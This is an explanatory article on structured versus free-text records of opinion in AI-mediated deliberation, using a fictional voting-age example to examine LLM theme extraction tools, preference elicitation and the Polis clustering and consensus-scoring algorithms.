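# Structured and unstructured representations of human preferences and beliefs in AI-mediated deliberation

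## What structured and unstructured records of opinion are

In AI-mediated deliberation, people give views and reasons on a shared question, and an AI system collects, combines or responds to them as the group works toward a result. To do this, the system has to represent what each person wants and thinks. An unstructured representation records these views as free text, speech or transcripts, with no fixed fields. A structured representation has fixed fields or relations that a program can compute on, such as votes, rankings, scores, probabilities or a graph of arguments. Most working systems use both, so the practical choice is at what stage to convert one into the other and who does it.

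Suppose a town asks its residents whether to lower the voting age in local elections from 18 to 16. One resident, Dana, writes:

> I'd let sixteen-year-olds vote in town elections, but only if the schools teach civics first. Most of the kids I coach couldn't tell you what the council does. I think a proper class would fix that.

Dana is fictional, but *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) uses the same question to explain how an AI system might find common ground in a divided group. Here is her view in six structured forms, with illustrative numbers.

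| Form | Dana's record |
|---|---|
| Vote on "Lower the voting age to 16" | Agree, disagree or pass (none of them fits) |
| Ranking of three options | Lower with civics, then keep 18, then lower without civics |
| Scores by issue, 0 to 10 | Lower voting age: 6. Compulsory civics: 9 |
| Probability with a value attached | 0.8 that young voters are well informed if they take the class, 0.2 if they don't. Informed young voters: +10. Uninformed: −5. Keeping 18: 0 |
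| Argument map | Under "Lower the voting age to 16", an objection: "Sixteen-year-olds don't know what the council does." Under the objection, a reply: "A civics class would teach them" |
| Embedding | (0.21, −0.07, 0.44, …), and so on for hundreds of numbers |

The vote captures Dana's condition poorly, partly because of how the statement is worded. If another resident adds "Lower the voting age to 16 once the schools teach civics", Dana can agree with that. The ranking does better because whoever wrote the three options included her condition in them. The scores don't show the condition at all, since a resident who wants both measures and sees no connection between them could enter the same 6 and 9.

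The probabilities and values hold the most information, and they permit a calculation. Lowering the age with the class is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) = 7 to Dana. Lowering it without the class is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−5) = −2, and keeping it at 18 is worth 0. This matches her ranking. If *p* is the chance that the class works, she favours lowering the age with the class as long as 10*p* − 5(1 − *p*) is above zero, so she would change her mind if *p* fell below one third. But Dana wrote no numbers, and "would fix that, I think" might mean 0.6 or 0.95, so somebody has to ask her or guess.

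An argument map, by contrast, records the reasoning but not who holds it. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) describes Kialo, an online forum where participants attach claims for or against an opening statement or each other's claims, and vote on how much impact each claim has. A reader of the resulting tree can see that a civics class is an answer to an objection, but cannot tell from the tree alone how Dana would vote.

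An embedding is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text, so that similar texts lie close together. Embeddings are structured because a program can measure the distances between them, but Dana could not look at any one number and say whether it is right. It is also unclear what "similar" means. According to *Embeddings for Preferences, Not Semantics* (2026), developers train off-the-shelf embedding models mainly on tasks about meaning, such as retrieval and textual similarity, and the models may pick up shared topic, style and wording. For example, "Lower the age, but only if schools teach civics" and "Don't lower the age, even if schools teach civics" share most of their words but conflict on whether to lower the age.

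### The basic terms

Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation minimally, as mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. They contrast it with aggregation, the counting of votes, but note that established democracies usually need both, with people talking first and then voting if they still disagree. According to Konya and colleagues, a core feature of deliberation is that people's preferences change as they learn facts and learn what others want. Any record of a view therefore describes it only at the time it was recorded. Dana's text has some advantage over her vote in this respect, because it indicates what she would do if the school board announced a civics class.

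A mediator is the AI system or person that takes in participants' views and proposes statements or agreements to the group. Tessler and colleagues use the term for a system that writes statements of common ground and submits them to the participants for approval. Other people or systems gather the opinions and manage live conversation.

A preference is what a person would rather have, given the options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the standard form, "Agent A prefers X to Y", which is subjective (it belongs to someone) and comparative (it needs two items). Theorists often add two conditions. Completeness means the person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that someone who finds X at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, also finds X at least as good as Z.

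A form that asks for a full ranking requires both conditions, but real people often meet neither. If the form adds a fourth option, lowering the age to 17, Dana may have no view on where to rank it. She may just need a minute's thought, she may be able to decide either way, or she may be unable to compare the options at all. A blank field doesn't show which of these is true. If she preferred X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, pairwise votes could record that, but a single ranking could not.

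A belief is what a person takes to be true or likely, including what an option would lead to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, roughly, as the attitude of taking something to be the case, which need not involve thinking hard about it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes beliefs, which are true or false depending on how the world is, from desires, which are satisfied or unsatisfied. A trial in two schools might refute the belief that "a proper class would fix that", but no trial could refute Dana's wish for voters who know what they are voting on.

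That wish is a value, something she wants for its own sake. Konya and colleagues call such wants terminal and contrast them with instrumental wants, which are for things people believe will bring about something else they want. In their example, a person opposes nuclear reactors because they believe reactors cause cancer, and their terminal want is for people not to die slowly and painfully. Dana's demand for a civics class is also instrumental, so it mixes a value with a belief. A number beside an outcome, like the +10 above, shows how much weight she gives that outcome, and a rule that gives every possible outcome such a score is a utility function.

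*Reasons for Action*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's description of a reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting. The entry separates this from a motivating reason, which actually guides what someone does. Deliberation systems mostly record a third kind, the reasons people state. Bächtiger and colleagues describe a shift among theorists of deliberation from "reasons" to the broader "relevant considerations", which include emotion, storytelling and testimony from a person's own life. Dana's remark about the kids she coaches is testimony. A form with one box for a premise and one for a conclusion would record "sixteen-year-olds don't know what the council does" but leave out how she knows.

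### From question to result

These systems go through much the same stages. They elicit input, represent it, combine it, return a result and check that result with the people it is about. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, describes the core as a loop. Participants contribute ideas and then give their attitudes to one another's ideas, and the platform feeds an overview back to the group, which prompts new ideas. Konya and colleagues divide the process by the kind of information involved. A prompt elicits perspectives, participants reveal preferences about those perspectives, and a "distillation" sums them up for people to read.

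In the town's case, the prompt is the question about the voting age, and Dana's paragraph is her perspective. The system can represent it by storing the paragraph unchanged or by sorting its content into a schema, a list of fields and allowed values. It may also show her other residents' statements and record her votes on them in an attitude matrix. This is a table with one row per participant and one column per statement, where each cell holds a vote or a blank. An aggregation rule, a fixed procedure such as a voting method, can then combine the rows, or a language model can draft a statement from the texts. The residents may receive a ranking of proposals, a picture of the opinion groups or a proposed agreement. They check it by voting on it or criticising it, and the process may repeat.

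A mistake in representing opinions affects every later stage. Suppose two of five residents want the voting age lowered whether or not schools teach civics, two want to keep it at 18, and the fifth is Dana. If the only field is a vote on "Lower the voting age to 16" and Dana's vote is recorded as "agree", the proposal passes 3–2 and the town may end up with her last choice, sixteen-year-old voters and no civics class. If her vote is recorded as "disagree", the proposal fails 2–3 and the age stays at 18. If the record instead holds all three options, lowering the age with civics beats keeping it at 18 by 3–2, because Dana joins the two who want it lowered anyway. It also beats lowering the age without civics by 3–2, provided that the two opponents would rather have the class than not. The residents' opinions are the same in all three cases, and a recount of the votes in the first two would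 find no error.

### Structure early, in the middle or late

Opinions can be structured at different points, including early on, when participants fill in the fields themselves. On Polis, for example, people vote on one another's short statements, though the statements are free text. Platforms commonly combine free text with structured responses in this way. In Grossi's survey of platforms, people may contribute ideas as independent texts, texts that refer to one another, or entries in a set format such as premise and conclusion, and they express attitudes as approvals, rankings or scores.

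Sometimes people talk or write freely, and a person or a model then fills in the schema, a step known as extraction. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) describes a system that prepares someone for a negotiation through conversation in ordinary sentences. One module reads the conversation so far and predicts 11 parameters about the user, including priorities, emotional state and leaning towards cooperation or competition. It writes these out as structured data for a separate dialogue module, which uses them to decide how to guide the user through eight phases, from building rapport through preferences and trade-offs to closing. In the trial scenario, the participant played one of three roommates. The other two were fictional, and the designers fixed their preferences in advance and hid them from both modules.

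In late structuring, opinions stay as text almost to the end. The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues discuss, drafts candidate group statements from participants' written opinions, then predicts how each person would rank them. It builds each ranking from predicted votes, which are estimates of how a participant would judge a statement they have not yet judged.

When structure is added later, participants have fewer boxes to fill in, but more of the record is somebody else's inference. If Dana clicks "agree", she chose that answer herself, even if the options were poor. If a model extracts "supports lower voting age: conditional", she could correct it if someone showed it to her. A predicted ranking of 32 drafts is much harder for her to inspect. Grossi raises a related worry that platforms that fill gaps in an attitude matrix with estimates attribute to participants attitudes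 they never explicitly accepted. This worry seems to apply at least as strongly to rankings predicted from a paragraph. The Habermas Machine partly addresses it by letting participants vote on the winning statements.

### The trade-off

Grossi says that whatever structure a platform imposes on contributions may make them easier to analyse, but somewhat constrains the form they can take. Once views are in a table, anyone can recount them, or try a different aggregation rule and see who loses by it. Grossi thinks this matters for democracy. He argues that nobody can in practice replicate the computation inside a large language model, and that nobody can justify a computation to the people it affects if it can't be replicated. He would therefore often prefer a simpler algorithm that does the job approximately, especially when the stakes are high.

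Tessler and colleagues write that platforms built on votes over separate statements have limited means of processing what contributions mean and may miss the reasoning behind them, which a group needs to find agreement. Yet they also want a formal voting rule inside their text-based system, because it gives the system's designers a visible way to control how much weight each perspective gets. Both sides therefore want some structure, but they disagree about how much a language model may do before votes are counted. The example of the five residents suggests that replicability alone cannot settle this, since a recount cannot restore a condition that the ballot had no room for. How much a given format loses has to be measured (see "What is lost when text becomes data").

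Structured records are limited by people's time too. Konya and colleagues imagine every human being contributing one item to a common table and then judging items nonstop for a year, at ten seconds each. Together they would fill 0.04% of the table. In a town where 1,000 residents each submit one statement, every resident would need about two hours and 47 minutes to vote on them all at the same speed. Large attitude matrices are therefore mostly blank, and systems estimate the missing entries.

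Survey researchers faced this choice long before any of these platforms existed. They have long used open-ended questions, and Singer and Couper (2017), in *Some Methodological Uses of Responses to Open Questions and Other Verbatim Comments*, argue for including more of them in quantitative surveys. The Pew Research Center reports that after the 2008 US presidential election, people gave very different answers about the issue that had mattered most to their vote depending on whether they chose from a list of five or used their own words. In the late 1980s the political scientist James Fishkin developed Deliberative Polling, which puts the same fixed questionnaire to people before and after they discuss an issue with one another and with experts. Online platforms later added argument trees and mass voting on participants' own statements, and language models made it possible to work directly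 from the paragraphs participants write. Participants must still read, write and come back as the discussion moves on, and *Habermolt* (2026) proposes delegating that work to AI representatives.

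## How speech and text are turned into structured data

Before a program can count Dana's view, a person or a model has to select parts of her paragraph and assign them to fields. British government departments already use software to do this in bulk. A team at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) built Consult, which sorts free-text answers to public consultations into themes, and the Department for Transport has a similar tool. The extraction problem is much the same as in deliberation, although people who answer a consultation don't deliberate with one another. Both departments have published tests comparing their tools with human readers.

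### The procedure

Speech first has to be transcribed. A meeting transcript also needs the speakers' names, because without them later steps can't distinguish two people agreeing from one person repeating herself.

The next step is to choose a schema, which Consult drafts from the responses. According to DSIT, a model labels each response as agreeing or disagreeing with the proposal, then lists topics from batches of responses that share a label. Further prompts merge topics that mean the same thing and reword them neutrally, so "freedom of choice" can cover people on both sides of a consultation on advertising unhealthy food. *Consult Evaluation* (2025), by the Incubator for AI team that built the tool, reports that policy staff then add, edit or remove themes.

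Human edits to the list of themes matter because later steps can assign only the themes on it. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) covers 11 questions for which researchers had drawn up their own themes. Without human edits, the tool found 124 of the researchers' 165 themes. About half of the themes it proposed matched none of the researchers' themes, though some of these may have been real themes that the researchers missed. Department staff read a random sample of responses and correct the list, which took one to five hours per 100 responses.

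Suppose the town clerk chooses a schema with a topic, a position (support or oppose), a strength from 1 to 5 and a supporting quotation. The next step is to split the input into units. Dana wrote three sentences, but the first contains both a preference and a condition, so there are four units. Separating the condition from the preference is risky, because "only if the schools teach civics first" means little without the words it limits. Consult avoids this problem by mapping whole responses to themes, but its single agree-or-disagree label then has to cover everything a person wrote.

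A language model now fills in the fields. It receives the definitions, the text and an instruction to answer in a fixed format, and a program checks that the answer follows that format. Consult's model also gives a reason for each theme it assigns. The Department for Transport runs several models and records a theme only if most of them assign it. The example below shows how Dana's paragraph might be recorded under the clerk's schema and under one with fields for conditions and beliefs.

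| Dana's words | Clerk's schema | Schema with conditions and beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| "I'd let sixteen-year-olds vote in town elections" | Voting age: support lowering | Voting age: support lowering |
| "but only if the schools teach civics first" | Civics class: support | Condition on lowering: schools teach civics first |
| "Most of the kids I coach couldn't tell you what the council does" | Voting age: oppose lowering | Belief, from her coaching: most of these kids don't know what the council does |
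| "I think a proper class would fix that" | Civics class: support | Belief: a class would fix this. How sure: not stated |

The clerk's schema has no field for the condition, so the model puts it in the nearest one and records Dana as wanting two separate things. The record also lists her support for the civics class twice, so a program that tallied entries would double-count it, and it shows her both supporting and opposing a lower voting age. A rule that keeps the latest entry on each topic would record her as opposed. But Dana didn't contradict herself, and a schema with a condition field would show her remark about the kids she coaches as her reason for the condition.

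Other contradictions are real, because people change their minds as they deliberate. Keeping both entries with their dates seems safer then than using a rule to pick one.

Blank fields also need careful handling, because an empty strength field could mean that Dana has no strong feelings, that she didn't mention them, or that the model missed them. The reviewers who checked Consult's work had two marks for such cases, neither of which was available to Consult. "None of the above" meant that a response made a substantive point that no listed theme covered, and "No reason given" meant that it had no substantive answer.

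Finally, the participant should confirm the record, ideally restated in ordinary words: "You'd lower the voting age to 16 once schools teach civics, and keep it at 18 until then. Is that right?" Consult instead has civil servants check its labels, without involving the people who wrote the responses. In a deliberation, the participants are still there to ask, and a system can also let them correct their records later (see "Keeping text and structure together").

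### How well Consult agrees with people

Tests of extraction usually compare a tool's labels with a person's. Precision is the share of the tool's labels that the person also gave, and recall is the share of the person's labels that the tool found. If TP is the number of labels they share, FP the number only the tool gave and FN the number only the person gave, then

precision = TP / (TP + FP), recall = TP / (TP + FN)

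F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. If a reader marks Dana's response with "civics teaching" and "what young people know", and the tool finds only the first, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. A tool that ticked all 20 themes on a list would have a recall of 1, but a precision of 0.1 and an F1 of only 0.18.

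The Incubator for AI computes F1 for each response and averages the results. Its largest test used a consultation on disability benefits and employment support, where 125 people reviewed 87,738 responses. The UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency* gives the figures for a review of the water industry. DSIT describes an earlier test on three questions with 200 responses each.

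| Test | Consult with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Early test, agreement on themes | 62% with a supervisor | 62% (and 70–73% with the supervisor) |
| Water industry, F1 | 0.79 and 0.82 with two groups | 0.74 |
| Disability benefits, F1 | 0.816 | 0.710 |
| Disability benefits, identical themes | 73% | 65% |

The Incubator concludes from the benefits test that Consult maps themes at least as well as a human process does. That conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the reviewers saw Consult's labels and amended them. Suppose two reviewers each change the labels on 27% of responses, independently of each other. Each then matches Consult on 73% of responses. But both leave the labels unchanged on only 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% of responses, so they match each other on those plus any they happen to change in the same way. Whoever wrote the first set of labels would therefore match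 each reviewer more often than the reviewers match each other.

People may also accept a label because it is already there, which psychologists call anchoring. The Department for Transport's tool had an F1 of 0.75 when compared with people who had coded the responses without seeing its labels, and 0.93 when compared with people who had corrected its labels. The two tests used different questions, so anchoring may not explain the whole gap, but 0.75 is probably the better guide to how well the tool works alone. In Consult's early test, both human labellers came closer than Consult did to a supervisor's answers, which were used as the standard.

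The press release on the water review also says that Consult agreed with "one or both" of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time. This comparison favors Consult, which could match either group on each response. The F1 scores for the same review show a smaller lead.

People often disagree about themes. On a set of campaign responses about benefits, two reviewers had an F1 of only about 0.48 with each other, and Consult scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against them. In a later round with one reviewer per response, Consult scored 0.86. The tool was the same in both rounds, so scores like these seem to depend heavily on who is checking and how the themes are worded.

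Errors in single responses may not matter much for a consultation. The Independent Water Commission (2025) asked people which outcome from the water system mattered most to them, and 361 of those who chose "other" explained why. The published result lists the top five themes, starting with nationalisation at 19% and safe and clean water at 16%. In the benefits test, the reviewers' corrections moved the common themes by an average of half a place in the rankings, and none by more than three places. But a mediator that predicts how Dana would vote on a draft agreement needs the themes in her row to be correct, and reviewers changed at least one theme in 27% of the rows.

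### Values and points of agreement

Consult's themes are topics, but a mediator also has to find what people value and where they agree, and the evidence for that may be spread over several speakers' turns. *Extracting Value, Value Tension, and Points of Agreement From Deliberation* (Singh, 2026) tests whether language models can do this. It is a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology with small samples, so its results are suggestive at most.

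Singh compared three ways of prompting language models to find three things in a transcript: values (principles that guide a speaker's judgement), value tensions (legitimate values in conflict) and consensus points (claims that several participants endorse). Zero-shot prompts only describe the task, few-shot prompts add worked examples, and chain-of-thought prompts tell the model to reason in steps. Singh tested each type of prompt with three models on six invented transcripts about public safety, which produced 54 outputs. Two people had coded the transcripts separately and then agreed on a final list.

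| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.596 | 0.492 | 0.540 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.511 | 0.449 | 0.478 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.555 | 0.365 | 0.441 |
| Few-shot | 0.523 | 0.732 | 0.610 |
| Zero-shot | 0.565 | 0.565 | 0.565 |
| Chain-of-thought | 0.581 | 0.429 | 0.493 |

The few-shot figure is puzzling because it is higher than the F1 score of any few-shot pairing of model and prompt in the thesis. The best of the three scored 0.526, and pooling them can't give a higher result, so the two sets of figures must have been calculated differently. Averaging the pairings gives 0.49 for both zero-shot and few-shot prompts and 0.46 for chain-of-thought, so the thesis provides little reason to prefer few-shot prompts. The three models are also small enough to run on a local machine, and far more capable models exist.

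The two human coders often disagreed, which shows how hard the task is. They both marked 28 items in the test transcripts, but one marked another 43 and the other another 13, so their F1 with each other was 56 / (56 + 43 + 13) = 0.50. The best combination of model and prompt, Gemma 2 with a zero-shot prompt, scored 0.576 against the final list. By the thesis's counts, that list held 68 items, and the coders' first attempts would score about 0.94 and 0.57 against it. Gemma 2 therefore did about as well as the lower-scoring coder, even though that coder had helped to write the final list.

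Singh also had a larger model, DeepSeek R1 14B, grade the outputs from 1 to 5. Every pairing averaged above 4.5, so a team relying on such a grader would have thought that extraction was going very well. The grader rated chain-of-thought highest, though that strategy had the lowest F1, and its ranking of the nine pairings was almost uncorrelated with the ranking by F1 (−0.11).

### Inferring how much someone cares

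Some methods need numbers that show how strongly a person prefers each option. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* tests whether a model can infer such numbers from conversation. In its roommate scenario, the disputed issues are chores, guests and quiet hours.

The four modules of their system (prediction, dialogue, critic and summary) all run on GPT-4o. The prediction module gives each of its 11 parameters, such as how important quiet hours are to the user, a rating from 1 to 5 and a short rationale. The dialogue module is instructed not to offer solutions. The critic reviews each draft reply before the user sees it and rejects drafts that ask more than one question or repeat an earlier one. Afterwards, the summary module turns the transcript and ratings into a one-page report for a human mediator. The report ranks the user's priorities and separates the non-negotiable points from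 the flexible ones.

In the first experiment, 20 students talked with the system for 8 to 10 minutes and 18 talked with a professional mediator. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the system and from 3.09 to 3.73 with a professional. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone also rose by similar amounts in the two groups. Only the students who talked with a professional became significantly more confident about negotiating, and neither group felt significantly better prepared to understand the other side.

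The system inferred preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its final root-mean-square error (RMSE) was 0.61, 36% lower than the mediators' 0.95. RMSE is the square root of the average squared error, so large errors count for more. For example, if a student rates chores, guests and quiet hours at 4, 2 and 5 and the system predicts 4, 3 and 4, the errors are 0, 1 and 1 and the RMSE is √(2/3), or about 0.82.

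Bergen and Kraus consider this result consistent with a benefit from separating prediction from dialogue. They did not test whether GPT-4o could infer preferences just as well with a single prompt that did both jobs, so the experiment can't show that the separation helped. The human mediators also had to conduct the conversation, while the prediction module only had to rate.

The conversations may also have changed the preferences they were meant to reveal. About 37% of the system's messages affirmed what the user had said, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. Students rated the three issues as slightly more important after talking with the system (+0.20 on average). They rated them as less important after talking with a human mediator (−0.36), which suggests that they had become more flexible.

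For the second experiment, Bergen and Kraus told the dialogue module to affirm less and to challenge vague answers, and made the critic stricter. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 16.8%. Confidence about negotiating rose significantly, but the gains in trust and in confidence about the outcome were no longer statistically significant. The experiment had no human mediators and no concurrent group using the old prompts, so it can't show that the new prompts caused the differences in what students reported.

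### Typical errors

Models sometimes record a position that nobody took. While tuning the prompts on House of Commons debates, Singh found that models reported points of consensus that only one speaker supported, and mistook one person weighing two options for a conflict of values. In the last round of tuning, precision for value tensions was 0.125, so seven out of eight reported tensions were wrong. Singh required a quotation for every item and counted made-up quotations as errors, which a program could find by searching the transcript. But a real quotation can still be misinterpreted. Dana's remark that "Most of the kids I coach couldn't tell you what the council does" might become "sixteen-year-olds don't know what the council does", although Dana never gave the kids' ages.

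Consult's errors seem to run more towards leaving things out. In the benefits test, reviewers added 19,047 theme labels and removed 6,498.

Lost conditions are harder to detect, because an F1 score compares labels within a schema and doesn't measure what the schema leaves out. If Consult and a reviewer both file Dana's response under "civics teaching", the F1 score is a perfect 1. Dana's record then differs from that of a resident who thinks civics teaching is a waste of time only in the agree-or-disagree label, and neither the tool's version nor the reviewer's includes Dana's condition. The "None of the above" mark would not help much, because Dana's topic is on the list. Reviewers used that mark for 4.5% of responses in the benefits test, which suggests that few responses fell outside the listed topics.

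A record can also have the right position but the wrong strength. For example, a model might record Dana's "I think" as near certainty. An RMSE of 0.61 is small on a five-point scale, but it is an average, and some people's ratings will be off by a full point or more. An error that large can change which agreement a program picks (see "Searching for an agreement with structured preferences").

### Asking instead of inferring

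If a field is empty or doubtful, the system can ask the person about it. *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li et al., 2023) proposed generative active task elicitation, in which a language model questions people about what they want. It started from the premise that people lack perfect insight into their own preferences, so the prompts they write leave things out. In active learning, an older method, a program picks examples for a person to label. Li and colleagues let the model ask open questions in ordinary language, and reported that this could overcome many of the problems of both prompts and examples.

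For Dana, an open question could be "What would you want if the schools couldn't offer the class?" Her answer would go straight into the record, so nobody would have to guess it from the words "only if".

The 2026 roommate study gives this some support, since the system's estimates of what people cared about became more accurate as the conversation went on. But Bergen and Kraus did not compare different ways of choosing questions, so part of the gain may come from the system having more text.

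People will only answer so many questions, and *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) belongs to a line of work that uses probability theory to choose which ones to ask. In the simplest version, a system assigns a probability to each possible answer and asks the question whose answer is most uncertain. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. Suppose a model is 90% sure that Dana would keep the voting age at 18 if there were no class, and considers it equally likely that she thinks the class would work for nearly everyone or just for most people. The entropy is 0.47 bits for the first question and 1 bit for the second, so the system would ask the second.

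That would be a poor choice for the town. The answer to the second question wouldn't change Dana's ranking, because she favours lowering the age with the class as long as she thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of working. The answer to the first question could decide the result. If the schools can't offer the class, two of the five residents still want the age lowered, two want to keep it at 18, and Dana has the deciding vote.

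## Vote tables and text embeddings

Extraction goes wrong when a person or a model misreads what a participant wrote. Polis, an open-source platform that government agencies in many countries have used, avoids most of these errors because participants record their own views. They write statements of up to 140 characters and vote agree, disagree or pass on other participants' statements, which they see one at a time. They can't reply to a statement, but they can add a new one. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021) explain in *Polis* how the software uses the votes to show where a group agrees and where it splits.

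### From votes to a map

An attitude matrix records each vote as +1 for agree, −1 for disagree or 0 for pass. Here is a small one for the town's voting-age question. Omar and Ruth want the age lowered whatever the schools do, and Piotr and Lena want to keep it at 18.

| | "Lower the voting age to 16" | "Lower the voting age to 16 once the schools teach civics" | "The schools should teach civics" |
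|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0 | +1 | blank |
| Omar | +1 | +1 | blank |
| Ruth | +1 | blank | −1 |
| Piotr | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Lena | −1 | blank | +1 |

Polis fills each blank with the average of the votes in its column. In the second column that is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33, so Lena's cell leans towards agreement. This is probably wrong, since she opposes lowering the age and Piotr, who otherwise votes as she does, disagreed with the statement. The average doesn't take into account Lena's votes on other statements.

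Next, Polis uses principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which the rows differ most, and plots each participant as a point on a flat map. PCA first subtracts the column averages, so every filled-in blank becomes zero, and people who have voted on few statements end up near the middle of the map whatever they think. To correct for this, Polis multiplies each person's distance from the centre by √(*C*/*C*ₚ), where *C* is the number of statements and *C*ₚ is the number that person voted on. Someone who has voted on 25 of 100 statements ends up twice as far from the centre as they would without the correction. Polis also drops people with fewer than seven votes. Small and colleagues describe their treatment of missing votes as somewhat ad hoc. They also say the method needs at least dozens of people and tens of statements, so it would not work on the table above.

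Polis then groups the points with k-means, which looks for a given number of centres that minimise the sum of squared distances from each point to its nearest centre. Polis tries two to five groups and picks the number that best keeps points close to their own group and far from the others.

Polis had its first large test in national policymaking in 2015, when the vTaiwan project used it to discuss whether and how Uber should operate in Taiwan. Nearly 2,000 people took part and submitted almost 200 statements. Moderators removed statements that were unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software dropped people with too few votes, which left 98 statements and 1,238 people. They formed two groups, one for Uber and one against, but both agreed that drivers should have liability insurance and that the government should make taxis as good as Uber. Responses depended heavily on wording. The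 group against Uber tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but did not dispute that the taxi service could be better.

The first direction on the Uber map accounted for 22% of the variation in votes and the second for 6.2%, so the map left out about 72%. Polis forms its groups from positions on the map, so it will put people who differ only in the remaining 72% in the same group.

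### The consensus score

To find common ground, Polis gives each statement a group-aware consensus score. For each group, it estimates the chance that a member agrees with the statement, and then multiplies the estimates together:

score = product over all groups of (agrees + 1) / (votes + 2)

"Votes" includes passes, so a pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. Suppose 100 residents are split into a group of 90 and a group of 10, and everyone votes on both of these statements.

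| | Agree in the group of 90 | Agree in the group of 10 | Agree in total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 88 | 1 | 89 | 89/92 × 2/12 = 0.16 |
| Statement B | 65 | 7 | 72 | 66/92 × 8/12 = 0.48 |

Statement A has more support overall, but statement B scores three times as high because most people in both groups agree with it. Small and colleagues intend the score to protect minorities from the majority. *“Coherent Mode” for the World’s Public Square* (Megill, Barry and Small, 2022) classes the score and the algorithm behind Twitter's Birdwatch as "bridging-based" ranking methods, because both can bring forward statements supported by people who usually disagree.

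The added 1 and 2 make the estimate ½ for a group that has not voted yet, so a statement can rank near the top for lack of evidence. If 88 of the 90 agree with statement C and none of the 10 has seen it, its score is 89/92 × 1/2 = 0.48, just above statement B's. If two of the 10 then see it and disagree, the score halves to 0.24.

The score also depends on how Polis groups participants, even if no votes change. Suppose it splits the group of 90 into two groups of 45, with 45 of statement B's 65 supporters there in one and 20 in the other. B's score falls from 0.48 to 46/47 × 21/47 × 8/12 = 0.29. Statement D has the same seven supporters among the 10 but only 62 among the 90, with 31 in each new group. Its score falls from 0.46 to 0.31, which puts it ahead of B.

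This problem can arise in real conversations. In *It Takes Three to Converse*, Gelauff (2026) studied 119 Polis conversations and, where possible, recalculated the number of groups from the final votes. The result matched the number Polis had reported in 70 of 112 conversations, was higher in 33 and was lower in nine. The numbers differ mainly because Polis updates its map while people are still voting and starts each update from the previous one, so the groups depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. The public data files contain only the final state. Gelauff does not claim that the recalculated groups are better, but advises organisers to run their own analysis once voting has closed.

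This weakens one of the main arguments for vote tables, that anyone can check the result. An outsider can recount the agreements in each published group and recompute the consensus scores, but cannot tell from the published votes why Polis grouped participants that way.

### Who sees which statement

Grossi says attitude matrices have blanks because people come and go during a deliberation, new statements keep arriving, and eventually there are too many statements for anyone to read. The median conversation that Gelauff studied had 128 statements, and participants cast an average of about 32 votes each.

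How full the table gets seems to depend mostly on the number of statements. In 48 of the conversations, there were few enough statements for people to finish, often because organisers approved few new ones. The median participant in these conversations voted on 93% of the available statements in a first session, compared with 15% in 64 more open conversations. But participants cast a similar number of votes (33 and 27) and spent just under four minutes in both kinds. Organisers who want a fuller table could therefore approve fewer statements, though they might leave out Dana's conditional statement.

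If people will vote on only about 30 statements, somebody must decide which 30. According to Grossi, a platform can show everyone the same ranked list, as LiquidFeedback does, or send different statements to different people, as Polis does. Grossi treats both as open research problems, because it isn't clear how to define a choice that best supports the deliberation. Polis picks statements at random, with chances in proportion to a priority score:

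priority = [*a* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + *E*) × (1 + 8 × 2^(−*S*/5))]²

Here *a* and *p* are the estimated shares of agree and pass votes, and *S* is the number of votes so far. *E* is larger for statements that separate people more on the map. The last factor is 9 for a new statement and falls towards 1 as votes come in, so new statements get an early chance.

The formula gives much higher priority to statements people agree with than to statements they reject. As Gelauff points out, if ten people have voted on each of two statements with the same *E*, one that all ten agreed with has 121 times the priority of one that all ten rejected. After 30 votes on each, the ratio is 961. A few early passes can also keep a statement out of sight for a long time. If the first people to see "Lower the voting age to 16 once the schools teach civics" are Piotr, Lena and their friends, Dana may never see the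 one statement that fits her view.

Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave all statements roughly equal chances of being shown instead. Gelauff found it by reading the source code. The data files don't record which statements each person saw or with what probability, so an outsider would have had trouble detecting the bug from the votes alone.

Some of the filled cells are also guesses, because Polis automatically records people as agreeing with the statements they submit. Gelauff used authors' earlier votes to predict their votes on their own statements, and the prediction was "disagree" for 18.5% of the 6,980 statements with enough data. This is a rough estimate based on correlations between statements, and some predictions will be wrong, but people do sometimes submit a statement to see what others think of it.

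### A short list that represents everyone

Council members will not read 128 statements, so the organisers need to pick a few. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (Halpern, Kehne and colleagues, 2022) shows that picking those with the most support can leave a large minority unrepresented. If 51% of participants agree with one set of statements and 49% with another, every statement picked may come from the first set.

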